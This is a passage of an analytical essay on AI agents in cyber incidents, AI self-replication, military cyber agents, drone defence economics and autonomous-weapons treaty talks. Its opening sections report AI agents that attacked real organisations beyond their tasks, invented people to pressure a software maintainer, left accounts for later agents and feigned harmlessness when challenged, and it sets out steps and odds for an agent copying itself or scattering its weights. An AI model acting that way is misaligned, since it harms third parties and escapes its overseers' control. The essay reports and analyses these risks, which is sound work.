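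The UK AI Security Institute (AISI)'s *Incident Report* (2026) describes 122 runs with seven models in July 2026. AISI had deliberately given the agents internet access. In ten runs, agents took 19 unsanctioned actions against real people and organisations. In the worst case, an agent tried to get malicious code into a public software project and invented several people to pressure the volunteer who maintained it. The volunteer refused, and AISI has found no real-world harm from any of the 19 actions.

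Mythos 5 took 17 of the 19 actions, in nine of its 43 runs (21%). GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two, in one of its 35 runs (3%). The runs weren't independent, because one agent left behind accounts and instructions that later agents found and used, so we can't treat 21% as the chance that Mythos 5 will misbehave.

AISI was reporting its own mistakes, so it had little reason to exaggerate. GitHub, the website where the agent approached the volunteer, confirmed that some of the activity broke its rules. Anthropic and AISI were arranging for METR to review their incidents.

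### Is "hostile" the right word?

GTG-1002 and the thieves were hostile, and Claude was their tool. In the other cases nobody wanted the attack, so whether the agents were hostile depends on what they were trying to do and what they understood.

| Agents | What they seem to have believed | What they did |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's agents at Hugging Face | The target was real and outside their task | Most carried on |
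| Opus 4.7 | The target was real, though in two of four runs it decided this must be part of the exercise | Carried on |
| Mythos 5 in Anthropic's test | A real attack would be wrong, but this was a simulation | Carried on |
| Anthropic's unreleased model | The target was simulated, then real | Stopped |
| Mythos 5 in AISI's test | Unclear, according to AISI | Tried to look harmless when somebody challenged it |

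None of these agents appears to have been trying to hurt anyone. Adrien Carreira, who helped write Hugging Face's account, told Fortune that the agent "wasn't trying to break things". Anthropic says it saw no evidence of a model pursuing a goal of its own.

Schneier (2026), in *More Incidents of AIs Going Rogue in Cybersecurity Challenges*, calls this "genie behavior", after the genie who grants a wish literally and ignores everything the wisher took for granted. The term fits Claude in Anthropic's tests, where the instructions set no limits on where to look for the flag. It fits the OpenAI agents less well, because some of them understood the limits of their task and ignored them. They wrote that they had been asked to attack a practice target, not Hugging Face.

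"Reckless" is a better word, at least to describe the behaviour. In criminal law, a reckless person sees that an act may well cause harm and does it anyway, without necessarily wanting the harm. Such harm would count as "artificial evil" in Floridi and Sanders's sense.

An agent trying to damage Hugging Face would have had no reason to stop once it understood the scorer. But if an agent is only trying to pass a test, it is less dangerous when it can pass honestly or give up, so developers can reduce the risk by removing impossible tasks. This won't be enough, because AISI's agents sometimes misbehaved even when they had everything they needed to solve the task properly, and GPT-6 Astra, a newer model, has since carried out unrequested attacks in a simulation.

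### Can AI agents copy themselves?

Somebody started every agent in these incidents. When many of OpenAI's runs ended early on 12 July, including those of the agents coordinating the attack, activity against Hugging Face fell sharply. A program that could copy itself to other computers might have continued.

Simple hostile programs have spread through computer networks for decades. Dubber and Lazar (2025), in *Military AI Cyber Agents (MAICAs) Constitute a Global Threat to Critical Infrastructure*, cite WannaCry and NotPetya, two computer worms that spread worldwide in 2017 and caused more than $14 billion in damage. Each was a few hundred kilobytes long and contained no AI.

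A large AI model is much harder to copy. Its weights, the numbers it learned in training, can take up hundreds of gigabytes, about a million times as much as one of those worms. To replicate, an agent would have to get hold of its own weights, which developers guard. It would then need money to rent computers powerful enough to run them, or a way to use somebody else's. Finally, it would have to start the copy and keep it running after the computers' owners noticed.

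An agent could spread without moving its weights by copying only a small program that sends requests to an AI company's servers. It would need an account, but criminals already steal accounts. Anthropic describes an attacker who used one stolen key for about three weeks. However, the company can cut off every copy that depends on its model.

AISI has separately tested the skills a model needs to replicate itself. The best models' success rate rose from under 5% to over 60% in two years. AISI cautioned that the tests were simplified and that models were unlikely to replicate themselves under real conditions, where they would have to complete all the steps in order without anyone stopping them.

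An AI agent can score well on the individual steps of replication and still have a low chance of completing the whole process. For example, if replication takes four independent steps and an agent has a 60% chance of completing each, its chance of completing all four is 0.6⁴, or about 13%.

The agent could try more than once, so whether it spreads depends on how many working copies each copy makes before somebody shuts it down. If each copy gets three attempts, it makes 0.39 new ones on average, and the population soon dies out. If each gets ten attempts, it makes about 1.3, and one agent would have about 13 descendants in the tenth generation alone. Defenders can stop the spread by keeping the average below one, even if some attempts succeed. Boudry and Müller disagree about much else, but both consider this kind of uncontrolled copying a grave danger.

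AISI's self-replication results predate the models that misbehaved in July 2026, and those models may well be better at copying themselves. In the July incidents, agents found passwords, took over outside computers and left resources for later agents. But Mythos 5 failed when it tried to get money to pay for a phone number, and had to find a free way to open the account. Anthropic says none of its models copied itself out of the test environment.

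Attacks can also spread without model weights being copied. OpenAI's agents shared passwords and techniques in writing, and hundreds of other agents used them within hours. AISI's agents passed accounts from one run to the next. In both cases, an organisation supplied the new agents by starting more tests, but an outsider who found such material could use it too.

### Military cyber agents

Dubber and Lazar think the greatest danger will come from armies. They define a military AI cyber agent as a fully autonomous agent that plans and carries out attacks on computers, and they argue that states will inevitably build such agents and may lose control of them. They say people who worry about AI have focused either on a future superintelligence or on physical weapons, which, unlike cyber agents, run out of fuel and ammunition.

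A 2025 paper divides a cyber-attack into seven stages, from gathering information to doing the intended damage. AI tools could already help with every stage at the time, although agents were still weakest at deciding on their own what to do inside a network. According to the paper, the main remaining task was to connect the tools reliably. It found no public evidence that anyone had deployed a complete system.

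Later events support this part of their argument. GTG-1002 connected ordinary hacking tools through Claude, with people approving the key steps. OpenAI's agents then divided up the work and carried on an attack for days without human direction. They also got in one another's way and spent days on a scoring rule that didn't exist, so a military that needed to disable a particular network on a particular day would want a more dependable system.

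Dubber and Lazar also expect states to aim their agents at electricity, water and fuel supplies, because threatening to cut these off can force an enemy to give in. A small country might also build a "dead hand", which would retaliate automatically if an enemy destroyed its government or cut the country off from the internet. States could then deploy agents before testing them properly, for fear of falling behind.

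States also have reasons for caution. A spy usually wants to stay hidden in a few valuable networks, as GTG-20006 tried to do, and an agent that copies itself widely is more likely to be caught. It might also damage the networks of the state that released it or its allies. These risks matter less for a dead hand, because a government that expects to be destroyed has little to lose from losing control of the agent. A dead hand is therefore a more convincing reason than spying for a state to build an agent it can't easily recall, but it would appeal to only a few governments.

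Dubber and Lazar imagine an agent that stores pieces of itself on computers all over the world. If defenders removed some pieces, the rest would replace them. Defenders might not notice the agent's network traffic, since thieves have taken hundreds of gigabytes from large companies without the companies promptly noticing.

But Dubber and Lazar admit that a scattered model would be slow. Suppose ten computers in different countries each hold a tenth of the model, and a message takes a tenth of a second to get from one to the next. Each word or part of a word would require a pass through all ten computers, which takes about a second, so writing 1,000 of them would take about 17 minutes. That delay might not matter for an agent that waits months before it strikes, but it would be a serious handicap against defenders who were closing off the agent's access as it worked. Dubber and Lazar call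 such problems engineering hurdles and think well-resourced states could overcome them within a few years.

There is least evidence of attacks on infrastructure. The most detailed example given is an agent that wipes an election commission's voter records eight days before a vote, which would be a serious attack but wouldn't disrupt a physical service such as water supply. The agents in the 2025 and 2026 cases mostly stole passwords and data. In the case closest to infrastructure, criminals who had broken into an energy company claimed they could control the current in customers' electric-car chargers, but Anthropic reports this only as a claim. Getting into a utility's office computers is also easier than making its pumps or generators fail, which may require access to separate machines and knowledge of how they work.

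Dubber and Lazar have better evidence for proliferation. A group called the Shadow Brokers published some of the US National Security Agency's hacking tools, which quickly spread to other attackers. Dubber and Lazar warn that someone who obtained only the weights of a military AI agent could rebuild the rest of the agent. That person would still need expensive computers to run it, which would rule out most lone hackers but not a rival state or a rich criminal group.

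## Can defences keep up?

The number of malicious machines matters less than the number that get past the defences. When defenders already stop most attacks, a modest improvement makes a large difference. *As Russia breaks air attack record, Ukraine's interception rate climbs to 90%* (Kossov, 2026) reports that the rate rose from 80.2% in December 2025 to 90% in March 2026. About 10 of every 100 drones then got through instead of 20, so Russia would have had to launch twice as many to land the same number. In May, Mykhailo Fedorov, then Ukraine's defence minister, said Russia's Shahed launches were growing by 35% a month, according to *Shahed interception rate by interceptor drones doubles over past four months* (Interfax-Ukraine, 2026). At that rate, launches double in about ten weeks.

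### How to stop a drone

A jammer drowns out a drone's radio signals with noise. It can block the pilot's commands, the drone's video feed, or the satellite signals the drone uses to find its position. A jammer at the target has an advantage over the pilot because radio signals weaken with distance, and by the end of the flight the drone is usually much closer to the jammer. One jammer can stop many drones without using any ammunition. But a jammer works only on the frequencies it covers, it can cut off the defenders' own drones and radios, and it has no effect on a drone that doesn't need a signal.

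Guns work on any drone they can hit. Ukraine's mobile fire groups drive to places where they expect drones to pass, and larger systems such as the German Gepard aim by radar. But guns reach only a few kilometres, and their crews need time to aim. *Ukraine's new interceptor drone moves toward mass production after first kills* (Katola, 2026) reports that faster Russian drones can cut the time a fire group has to react from about a minute to as little as six seconds. In a city, bullets that miss can also hit people or buildings.

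An interceptor drone chases the attacking drone and rams it or explodes next to it. Radar usually shows the crew roughly where to send the interceptor, and a pilot then steers it by camera. The interceptor has to be faster than its target or start in front of it. Crews told the BBC that some Shaheds had become too fast for them, according to UA.News' *Ukraine intercepts 70% of jet-powered drones* (2026). Fog also makes interception harder.

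Lasers heat one spot on a drone until something fails. Each shot costs little more than the electricity, but the beam has to stay on that spot, often for several seconds, and fog, rain and dust weaken it. A laser can attack only one drone at a time. A microwave weapon sends out a pulse that disrupts or burns out electronics, so it could stop a whole group of drones, including autonomous ones. Its range is short, shielding can protect a drone, and the pulse may damage friendly equipment. Neither weapon appears in the General Staff's list of the forces that stopped drones over Ukraine in late November 2026.

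Nets are the simplest defence against small drones. Soldiers hang them over roads and trenches, where they tangle a drone's propellers or set off its warhead before it reaches a vehicle. Nets need no warning and no power. But explosions tear holes in them, pilots look for openings, and they can't cover an entire city.

### How jamming encourages autonomy

Jamming gives attackers a reason to build drones that don't need a radio link. Pilots can switch to frequencies the jammers miss, until defenders jam those too. They can then control the drone through a fibre-optic cable, as some fighters in Myanmar do, or use terminal guidance to finish an attack after the link fails. Jamming satellite navigation likewise gives them a reason to use drones that find their way by comparing the ground below with stored pictures, as the ones at Zaporizhzhia did.

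The last step is a drone that finds its own target and needs no link to an operator at any point. Jamming makes such drones more attractive but not inevitable, since a fibre-optic cable defeats the same jammers and lets a person choose the target. Both armies in Ukraine still use terminal guidance far more often than autonomous targeting.

Jammers alone would not stop autonomous drones, so defenders also need ways to physically destroy them. Attackers adapt to these defences too. *A war of drones* (Harasym, Kelm and Holovinskyi, 2026) describes how Ukraine's interceptors did well against Shaheds in the spring, and Russia then turned to jet-powered drones. Russia launched about 350 of them in June and 1,500 in July, and the gap between launches and interceptions widened. The jets got past the interceptors by being faster, which didn't require better targeting software.

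### How many get through?

Ukraine's General Staff publishes detailed interception figures. UA.News' *Defense forces shot down more than 4,800 Russian drones in October 2026* (2026) gives the General Staff's count for long-range attack drones. UA.News' *Ukrainian air defense forces shot down 83% of Russian drones* covers a week in November and counts jet-powered Shaheds separately from other long-range drones, which include unarmed decoys. Libertad Digital's *Ucrania dispara su eficiencia en defensa aérea* (2026) gives a week's count of Lancets and Molniyas, the smaller attack drones that Russia uses near the front.

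| Period in 2026 | Drones | Launched | Stopped | Not stopped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| October | Long-range attack drones | 6,473 | 75% | 1,614 |
| 29 October to 4 November | Lancets and Molniyas | 7,947 | 91% | 722 |
| 22 to 28 November | Jet-powered Shaheds | 1,126 | 77% | 255 |
| 22 to 28 November | Other long-range drones, including decoys | Almost 800 | 91% | About 70 |

Jets made up nearly 60% of the long-range drones Russia launched in the November week but almost 80% of those Ukraine failed to stop, according to *Ukraine shot down 77% of Russia's jet Shaheds in a week* (Vivdych, 2026). Ukraine stopped 83% of all long-range drones that week. If Russia had launched only jets, Ukraine would have stopped 77%, even with its defences working just as well. Near the front, Ukraine stopped 91% of drones, but more than 100 a day still got through.

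Ukraine's General Staff has a reason to report success, and nobody outside it has confirmed these counts. One good week can also mislead. UA.News' *Ukraine's Air Defense Forces Shoot Down 60–80% of Russian Jet Drones* gives the General Staff's three-month average for one jet model, the Geran-4, as nearly 60%. Drones that get through don't always hit anything. On the night of 2 November, Ukraine stopped 154 of 193 drones, leaving 39, and officials recorded strikes at 26 locations.

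### The cost of stopping a hundred drones

Even a good defence can fail if it costs far more than the attack. Fedorov said that interceptor drones were hundreds of times cheaper than missile systems and dozens of times cheaper than Shaheds, as reported in *Ukraine doubles supplies of interceptor drones for air defense* (2026). He gave no prices, but the 2026 drone budget that Kryzhanivska reported averages about €3,300 per drone across all types. Suppose an interceptor costs that much, "missile systems" means missiles, and "hundreds" and "dozens" mean only 200 and 24. A missile would then cost €660,000 and a Shahed about €79,000, so a hundred Shaheds would cost Russia about €7.9 million.

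Suppose a missile hits 80% of the time and an interceptor drone 40%. These hit rates are invented. If the defenders fire two missiles at each Shahed, the chance that both miss is 0.2 × 0.2, or 4%. They need six interceptor drones for each Shahed to do about as well, since the chance that all six miss is 0.6⁶, or 4.7%.

| Defence | Number used | Cost | Shaheds expected to get through |
|---|---|---|---|
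| Missiles, two for each Shahed | 200 | €132 million | 4 |
| Interceptor drones, six for each Shahed | 600 | €2 million | 4.7 |

The missiles cost about 17 times as much as the attack, and the interceptor drones about a quarter as much. The defenders would use fewer of both if they could see whether each shot had hit before firing the next, but with six seconds to react, they might not have time for a second shot.

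The advantage disappears against the cheapest drones. Libertad Digital cites an estimate of about $1,500 for a basic Molniya, so a hundred would cost about $150,000. Six hundred interceptors, at the price assumed earlier, would cost more than ten times that. Jammers and nets make more sense against such drones, at least until the drones carry software or a cable that defeats jamming.

This comparison leaves out the value of what the Shaheds would have hit. A €660,000 missile is well worth its price if it saves a power station or an apartment building full of people. The comparison also leaves out the cost of radars and crews. And money can't always buy more missiles. Ukraine is severely short of interceptor missiles for its American Patriot systems, and any it fires at Shaheds can't be used against the ballistic missiles it needs them for.

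The example also leaves out the cost of defending every site. To protect 1,000 hospitals, markets and power stations against ten Shaheds each, a country would need 60 interceptors at every site. Those 60,000 interceptors would cost almost €200 million, not including crews. The attacker needs only ten drones and can pick the site with the worst defences.

### What happens when both sides spend more?

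Attackers can respond to more interceptors by buying more drones. *How does the offense-defense balance scale?* (Garfinkel and Dafoe, 2019) examines what happens when both sides invest more. Garfinkel and Dafoe model the attacker's expected success as a function F(A, D) of the attacker's investment A and the defender's investment D. Some earlier writers assumed a fixed ratio, so that an attacker who needed $3 million to overcome $1 million of defences would need $6 million to overcome $2 million. Garfinkel and Dafoe argue that the ratio usually changes as the amounts grow.

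One of their models describes an invasion. Suppose an army could cross a border at ten points, at most 1,000 soldiers from each side can fight at each point, and the attacker loses two soldiers for every defender it overcomes. The defender doesn't know where the attack will come, so it spreads its soldiers evenly. The attacker packs as many as it can into as few points as possible.

| Soldiers on each side | Defenders at each point | Points attacked | Attackers who break through |
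|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 100 | 1 | 800 |
| 2,000 | 200 | 2 | 1,200 |
| 3,000 | 300 | 3 | 1,200 |
| 4,000 | 400 | 4 | 800 |
| 5,000 | 500 | 5 | 0 |

When both armies grow, the attacker benefits at first because it can mass its extra soldiers against a weak point while the defender is still spread thinly. Further growth helps the defender, which eventually has enough soldiers to cover every point. Garfinkel and Dafoe call this pattern offensive-then-defensive scaling. They show that it will occur under certain conditions, including that full coverage of a point defeats an attack there and that the defender can eventually have enough soldiers for full coverage everywhere.

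In missile defence, the defender probably can't achieve full coverage, however much it spends. Garfinkel and Dafoe take a standard formula for the number of missiles that hit a ship:

Q × A × (1 − P)^(D/A)

Here A is the number of attacking missiles, D is the number of defending missiles, P is the chance that a defending missile hits its target, and Q is the chance that a surviving attacking missile hits the ship. If both sides double their missiles, D/A stays the same and the number of hits on the ship doubles. The defender could prevent this only by filling the air with so many missiles that nothing could pass, but its missiles would get in each other's way.

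If Q is 1, the same formula gives the number of Shaheds that got through in the cost example. An interceptor that explodes with the drone it hits can't stop a second one, so it behaves much like a missile. Garfinkel and Dafoe thought a defending swarm might do better, because its drones could hover around a target, coordinate closely and fight several attackers in turn. They considered it "plausible but far from certain" that growing swarms would eventually favour the defence.

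A defender with a great many drones may still lose if the drones' weapons have too short a range. *Scaling and Trade-offs in Multi-agent Autonomous Systems* (2026) simulated one swarm defending against another and found that when the defenders' weapons fell below a certain range, the attacking swarm became as effective as one 10 to 100 times its size. This result comes from one simulated scenario.

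Defence is also harder when there is more area to protect. An army might fill the air around one base with defences, but a government can't do this around every street where a crowd might gather. Even if Scharre was right in the *Slaughterbots* dispute that defences would appear, they would probably protect airfields long before shopping centres. The balance can also shift for reasons other than spending. Russia's jets made each of Ukraine's existing interceptors less useful, which in Garfinkel and Dafoe's terms changed the function that relates spending to outcomes.

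### Who finds the software flaws first?

Software gives the defence a better chance of reaching saturation, because a program has a finite number of flaws and a defender who fixes one protects every user who installs the update. Garfinkel and Dafoe model the search for zero-days, which are flaws that attackers know about and defenders don't. If a program has N flaws and the two sides search independently, the expected number of zero-days is

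min(N, A) × (N − min(N, D)) / N

where A and D are the numbers of flaws that each side's effort would find. Suppose a program has 100 flaws and both sides search equally hard. If each finds 10, the attacker can expect about nine that the defender missed. If each finds 50, the attacker has 25. At 90 each the number drops back to nine, and at 100 it is zero. Better AI search tools could therefore help attackers first and defenders later. If both sides' tools tend to find the same flaws, defenders do better than this.

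Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, thinks it may be approaching the later phase. Mozilla wrote in *The zero-days are numbered* that "defenders finally have a chance to win, decisively." According to CryptoSlate's *Firefox finds 20 year old bug and patches 14 months of fixes*, Mozilla fixed 423 security bugs in April 2026, after gaining access to Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, compared with about 420 in the previous 14 months.

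In the model, the result depends on the share of flaws that defenders have found, and nobody knows how many Firefox still has. In February, an older AI model, Claude Opus 4.6, found 22 vulnerabilities, which Anthropic notes is more than were reported from all sources in any single month of 2025. The hundreds of fixes two months later suggest that the February search found only a small share of the flaws. Mozilla attributes the increase to both more capable models and better ways of using them. If a stronger model searched just as hard and found almost nothing, that would be better evidence that few flaws remain, although programmers add new ones as they write new code.

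The model also treats a flaw as harmless once the defender has found it, but someone still has to write a fix and users have to install it. *Open-weight models*, by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, reports an October 2026 experiment in which the AI model GLM-5.3 turned security fixes that Mozilla had published but not yet shipped to users into working attacks on six Firefox releases, for roughly $1,000 each. Fixing flaws faster helps only if the updates reach users before attackers can work backwards from the fixes.

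### How much warning do defenders get?

GLM-5.3 is an open-weight model, meaning its Chinese developer, Z.ai, has published its weights for anyone to download and run. A company with a closed model can watch for misuse, ban accounts and withdraw the model. These controls have not prevented AI-run attacks, but they have cut some short. Once the weights are public, the developer can no longer do any of this, and users can often undo the training that makes the model refuse harmful requests.

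Open models have so far trailed the best closed ones, which gives defenders some warning of what attackers will soon be able to run without supervision. In May 2026 Epoch AI estimated that open models had trailed by an average of four months since January on its general capability index. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* reports a lag of 4–7 months on hacking, down from 6–10 months through most of 2025. The open model GLM-5.2, released in June, did about as well on short tasks as a closed model from February, but on a long simulated attack it only matched one from the previous November.

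The gap may no longer be shrinking. In October, Epoch AI measured a gap of 6 to 7 months on its own cyber index, using the newer GLM-5.3, but the tests differ too much to show a trend. There is some evidence that public tests understate the gap, by almost a factor of two according to the LessWrong post *how far behind are open models*. AISI may instead have overstated it, because it made no special effort to get the best out of the open models. AISI also warns that its results can't predict how soon open models will match the large jump in hacking ability that Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 made in April 2026.

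Price could matter as much as the date. AISI estimates that one long simulated attack cost about $85 with Claude Opus 4.5 or 4.6, $46 with the open model GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with another open model, DeepSeek V4-Pro. An attacker could run DeepSeek's model about 70 times for the price of one attempt with Opus. Repeated attempts won't help if the model gets stuck at the same step every time, but the low price makes attacks on thousands of badly protected targets affordable. AISI's simulated networks had no one trying to stop the intruder, so a well-run company would be harder to attack successfully.

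Software makers can use the best closed models to find flaws in their own code and ship fixes before open models catch up. Programmes such as Project Glasswing and Daybreak gave companies, foundations and governments more time to do this by giving them early access to frontier models, as jyn.dev's *a year to fix security* describes. Z.ai added two weeks by holding back GLM-5.3's weights while security partners evaluated it, according to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*. Defenders also benefit from open models. Hugging Face used GLM-5.2 to help defend itself against OpenAI's agents in July.

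For everyone else, defence depends on how quickly they can install updates. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* quotes Papadatos, a critic of open release, who points out that a ransomware gang can change its tactics in a week and a hospital can't. If a hospital needs six months to test an update on its scanners, a four-month warning is too short. But it could use those four months to disconnect the scanners from the internet, remove old accounts and make backups that an intruder can't reach. It can do all of this without knowing which flaw the next model will find.

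## Can international law stop the spread?

Defences reduce the number of successful attacks, but they don't stop anyone from building or selling the weapons. Governments could try to prevent both by treaty. Existing international laws apply to every weapon, and since 2014 diplomats have been discussing in Geneva whether autonomous weapons need additional rules.

### What the law already forbids

International humanitarian law, also called the law of war, applies to all weapons, whatever technology they contain. Attackers must aim only at fighters and military objects. They must call off an attack if they expect the civilian harm to be excessive compared with the military gain, and take feasible precautions to reduce that harm. They may not use a weapon at all if nobody can direct it at a military target, or if it causes needless suffering.

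A commander who releases a drone over a busy town when its software can't tell an army lorry from a bus is already breaking the law. The same drone might be lawful over an empty desert. This flexibility leaves much to the judgement of the army using the weapon, because the law sets no fixed error rate above which a targeting program becomes illegal.

The December 2025 draft from the UN's Group of Governmental Experts on lethal autonomous weapons restated that these duties fall on states, parties to a conflict and individuals, "not on machines". Parties to a conflict include rebels in a civil war, so Myanmar's resistance groups must spare civilians even though they never signed a treaty. A court can also convict the person who ordered an unlawful attack.

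The law of war does much less to limit proliferation, because it mostly governs how people use weapons once a war has started. Export rules aside, a state may generally build, store or sell a drone that has some lawful use. The law of war also doesn't apply to a terrorist attack in a country at peace, which falls under ordinary criminal law. A 1977 protocol to the Geneva Conventions requires its parties to check whether a new weapon would be legal, but the United States, Israel and Turkey haven't joined it. Governments that carry out these reviews examine their own weapons and seldom publish the results.

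### Two bans and limits on the rest

The ICRC and many states want a treaty that would ban some autonomous weapons and restrict the others. One ban would cover weapons whose effects users can't adequately anticipate and limit, and another would cover weapons that target people. The ICRC's *Working paper submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) proposes forbidding any autonomous weapon that reacts to the "presence, proximity or contact" of a person, or whose target profile represents one. That wording closely follows the 1997 Mine Ban Treaty's definition of an anti-personnel mine.

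A tank usually remains a lawful target, but a soldier stops being one as soon as he surrenders or is too badly wounded to fight. The ICRC finds it hard to imagine realistic combat in which an autonomous weapon could attack people without a serious risk of missing that change. It also worries that police forces would start using such weapons, although human rights law lets them use force only as a last resort.

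The remaining autonomous weapons could attack only objects that are military by nature, such as missiles, warships and military radars. Many other objects become lawful targets temporarily because of how people use them. The ICRC's example is a civilian bus that carries troops and then goes back to carrying passengers before the weapon strikes.

This proposal would give fairly clear answers in the most disputed cases. Armies could keep the Phalanx for shooting down missiles and the Harpy for attacking military radars, but they could not send a Kargu-2 to hunt retreating soldiers. The propane tanks at the petrol station in Zaporizhzhia are not military by nature, so software could not select them as targets even if army lorries sometimes filled up there.

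The ban on targeting people would have a drawback if armies fell back on artillery, which Nasu considers no more humane than small autonomous drones. The ban also doesn't protect soldiers as such, since the treaty allows attacks on tanks, which would kill their crews. It rests on the claim that software can recognise a tank far more reliably than it can recognise a soldier who is surrendering.

### What the experts agreed in September

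The report the GGE adopted on 4 September 2026 has no legal force of its own. It lists elements that governments could use in a future instrument, and recommends that the CCW's Review Conference endorse them and decide by consensus how to continue the work. The elements include a definition of LAWS, a statement that the law of war applies, some prohibitions, and measures on human control, risk and accountability.

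Getting 128 states to agree on the report required compromises. Austria complained that a few delegations had forced major changes at the last minute. At a preparatory meeting the following week, various delegations described what they thought the report had lost, according to a United Nations transcript.

| In the December 2025 draft | Outcome |
|---|---|
| A ban on use if the effects "cannot be anticipated and limited" | Cut |
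| A ban on making, stockpiling or transferring LAWS that nobody could use lawfully | The chair removed it on 3 September |
| Use against military objects only | Gone by the July 2026 draft |
| No major change to the mission by the system itself without human intervention | Cut |
| A new legal review after a significant modification | Cut |
| Regard for ethics | Cut |
| Human judgement and control to ensure that users obey the law | Kept, with different wording |
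| Steps against bias, including bias in data | Kept in some form |
| Responsibility stays with people | Kept |

The Group also dropped a requirement that the weapons be predictable, reliable and traceable. Brazil said this language had been in every earlier version, but it isn't in the December draft, so it must have been added or restored in 2026. The rule against a system changing its own mission seems to have been removed in the last few hours, since Turkey was still recording its interpretation of it shortly before the final session.

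The United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026) records why the chair, In den Bosch, removed the paragraph on manufacture and transfer. He said some delegations rejected "shall" because it implied a treaty, while "should" might weaken duties that states already have. He suggested that the paragraph could return in future negotiations. Austria, Brazil and Belgium immediately regretted its removal, as did Chile, Cuba and New Zealand that afternoon, according to another United Nations transcript. Armenia and India also wanted the report to address diversion, in which weapons reach someone other than the approved buyer.

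The lost paragraph would have done less against proliferation than these regrets suggest, because it covered only weapons that "cannot be used in compliance" with the law of war. A drone that hunts soldiers might be lawful on a stretch of front with no civilians, so a state could still have made, stored and sold it. To stop such sales, a treaty would have to ban that type of weapon, as the ICRC proposes, or restrict who may buy it.

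The Group agreed that people must keep enough control to obey the law, but did not specify what that involves. Italy's delegate said people exercise this control "directly or indirectly", which might include programming the weapon beforehand. Turkey stated, in a session transcribed by the United Nations, that the text doesn't require constant direct control in every phase. States can therefore accept the text even if they disagree about whether an operator must approve each attack.

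The changes in wording follow the same pattern. In *Convention on Conventional Weapons Group of Governmental Experts* (2026), Human Rights Watch had asked the Group to put "human" before both "judgment" and "control", but the final phrase is "control and human judgment". According to a United Nations transcript, Greece accepted this because the text makes clear that humans exercise the control. In den Bosch also described the requirement as ensuring respect for the law "applicable in armed conflict". The July draft had referred to international law more generally, which Human Rights Watch welcomed because it clearly included human rights law. The narrower phrase is less useful for restricting police use of these weapons.

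It is less clear whether the limits on area and duration survived. The December draft called for limits on the types of target, the length and area of an operation, and the number of attacks a system could make by itself. Human Rights Watch found similar limits in the July draft. After the adoption, Norway complained that the report listed only some of the measures needed for human control, and the ICRC complained that it repeated general principles instead of giving specific guidance. Neither mentioned the loss of limits on area or duration, so some version of them may have survived. According to Digital Watch's *GGE on lethal autonomous weapons systems adopts 2023 report* (2023), the Group had already agreed in 2023 that states should limit target types, duration and scope.

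### The Review Conference in November

Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama proposed that the Review Conference, which opened in Geneva on 16 November 2026, launch negotiations on binding rules. By August, more than 70 states had said they were ready to negotiate on the basis of the Group's text, according to the campaign coalition Stop Killer Robots (2026).

At a meeting in September, Russia had objected that it saw no convincing argument for new restrictions, because the law of war already applied fully to weapons that use AI. It added that autonomous weapons could reduce the harm done in war, and that each state should decide for itself how to keep them under human control. Austria argued at the same meeting that another round of discussion would not solve any outstanding issues. It feared that states would otherwise adopt a "myriad" of national interpretations.

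Russia is right that the law applies to autonomous weapons. Sari and the ICRC both accept this, but they disagree about when in an attack a person has to make the legal judgement. If each state picks its own answer, one army may treat an attack as lawful when another would prosecute it. Austria's argument also has a weakness, because ten years of discussion did eventually produce an agreed definition, and a mandate to negotiate would not have removed any state's veto.

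Several governments had different reasons from Russia's for going slowly. The United States wanted more time to work out how existing rules apply and when a modified weapon needs a new review. It proposed a multi-year mandate with specialist subgroups, and voluntary exchanges about how each state applies the law. India warned against rules that would hold back legitimate research or stigmatise the technology. Singapore argued that a treaty would do little if the states most able to build these weapons didn't join. Israel stressed that the September report didn't settle what form any rules should take.

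Supporters of a treaty were losing patience. The ICRC's delegate said repeatedly that the old mandate was over, calling it "finished" and "discharged". Panama suggested that if the conference merely renewed that mandate, the experts should meet for no more than five days a year.

The conference ended early on 21 November without a commitment to binding rules. Governments agreed instead to "elaborate" a possible accord by 2028, according to an Associated Press report in the Los Angeles Times, *Nations agree to extend U.N. talks on AI killer robots*. Activists blamed mainly Russia, but also the United States. Anews reports that the experts are to develop an instrument and recommend its legal nature, including whether it should be a binding protocol.

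This goes further than the previous mandate, under which the experts wrote only elements of an instrument. Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, said the possibility of a binding treaty was "still open". But governments have put off their main disagreement until the end of the process, when any one of the 128 parties can still block the result.

### Votes in New York and a treaty elsewhere

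No state has a veto in the UN General Assembly, and large majorities there have supported action on autonomous weapons. Its disarmament committee approved the first resolution on them in 2023 by 164 votes to 5, with 8 abstentions. The next two passed by 161 to 3 in 2024 and 156 to 5 in 2025. In October 2026, 163 states backed a resolution that called on governments, in the ICRC's words, "to negotiate an instrument".

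The total has barely changed, but some important states have changed their votes. The United States voted for the 2023 and 2024 resolutions but against the 2025 one. Israel abstained on the first two and voted against the third. Russia opposed all three. The 2025 resolution, which the full UN General Assembly adopted that December, refers to proliferation to "unauthorized recipients and non‑State actors", so governments clearly have armed groups in mind. But such resolutions aren't binding, so a government can vote for one without giving up any weapons.

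The supporters could try a different procedure within the CCW. Panama suggested looking at Article 8 of the convention, which lets a majority of the parties call a conference on a new protocol. A majority of the 128 parties is 65, just one fewer than the 66 that Stop Killer Robots counted as ready to negotiate. CCW conferences also normally decide by consensus, so a majority might be able to start the talks but not finish them.

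States could also negotiate a treaty outside the CCW. Canada and other governments did this in the 1990s, when the CCW produced only weak rules on anti-personnel mines, and they agreed on a full ban in 1997. Another group of states banned cluster munitions in 2008. The UN General Assembly can also adopt a treaty by vote, as it did with the Arms Trade Treaty in 2013 after Iran, North Korea and Syria had blocked a consensus.

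South Africa wants a binding protocol but warns that moving the talks elsewhere would deepen divisions between states, and Russia calls such a move counterproductive. The 2017 treaty banning nuclear weapons illustrates the risk, since 122 states voted for it but no nuclear-armed state has joined. A treaty without the main military powers can still change what manufacturers, banks and allied armies are willing to do, but it would not directly restrain the states with the most advanced programmes.

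### Lasers, mines and chemical weapons

Earlier bans have worked best when armies didn't much want the weapon, outsiders could check who had it, and people found it repugnant. Autonomous weapons are a difficult case by those standards.

| Weapon | Military value | Ease of checking | Stigma |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blinding lasers | Low | Poor | Strong |
| Anti-personnel mines | Moderate, but high for some states with a hostile neighbour | Fair | Strong, now weakening in Europe |
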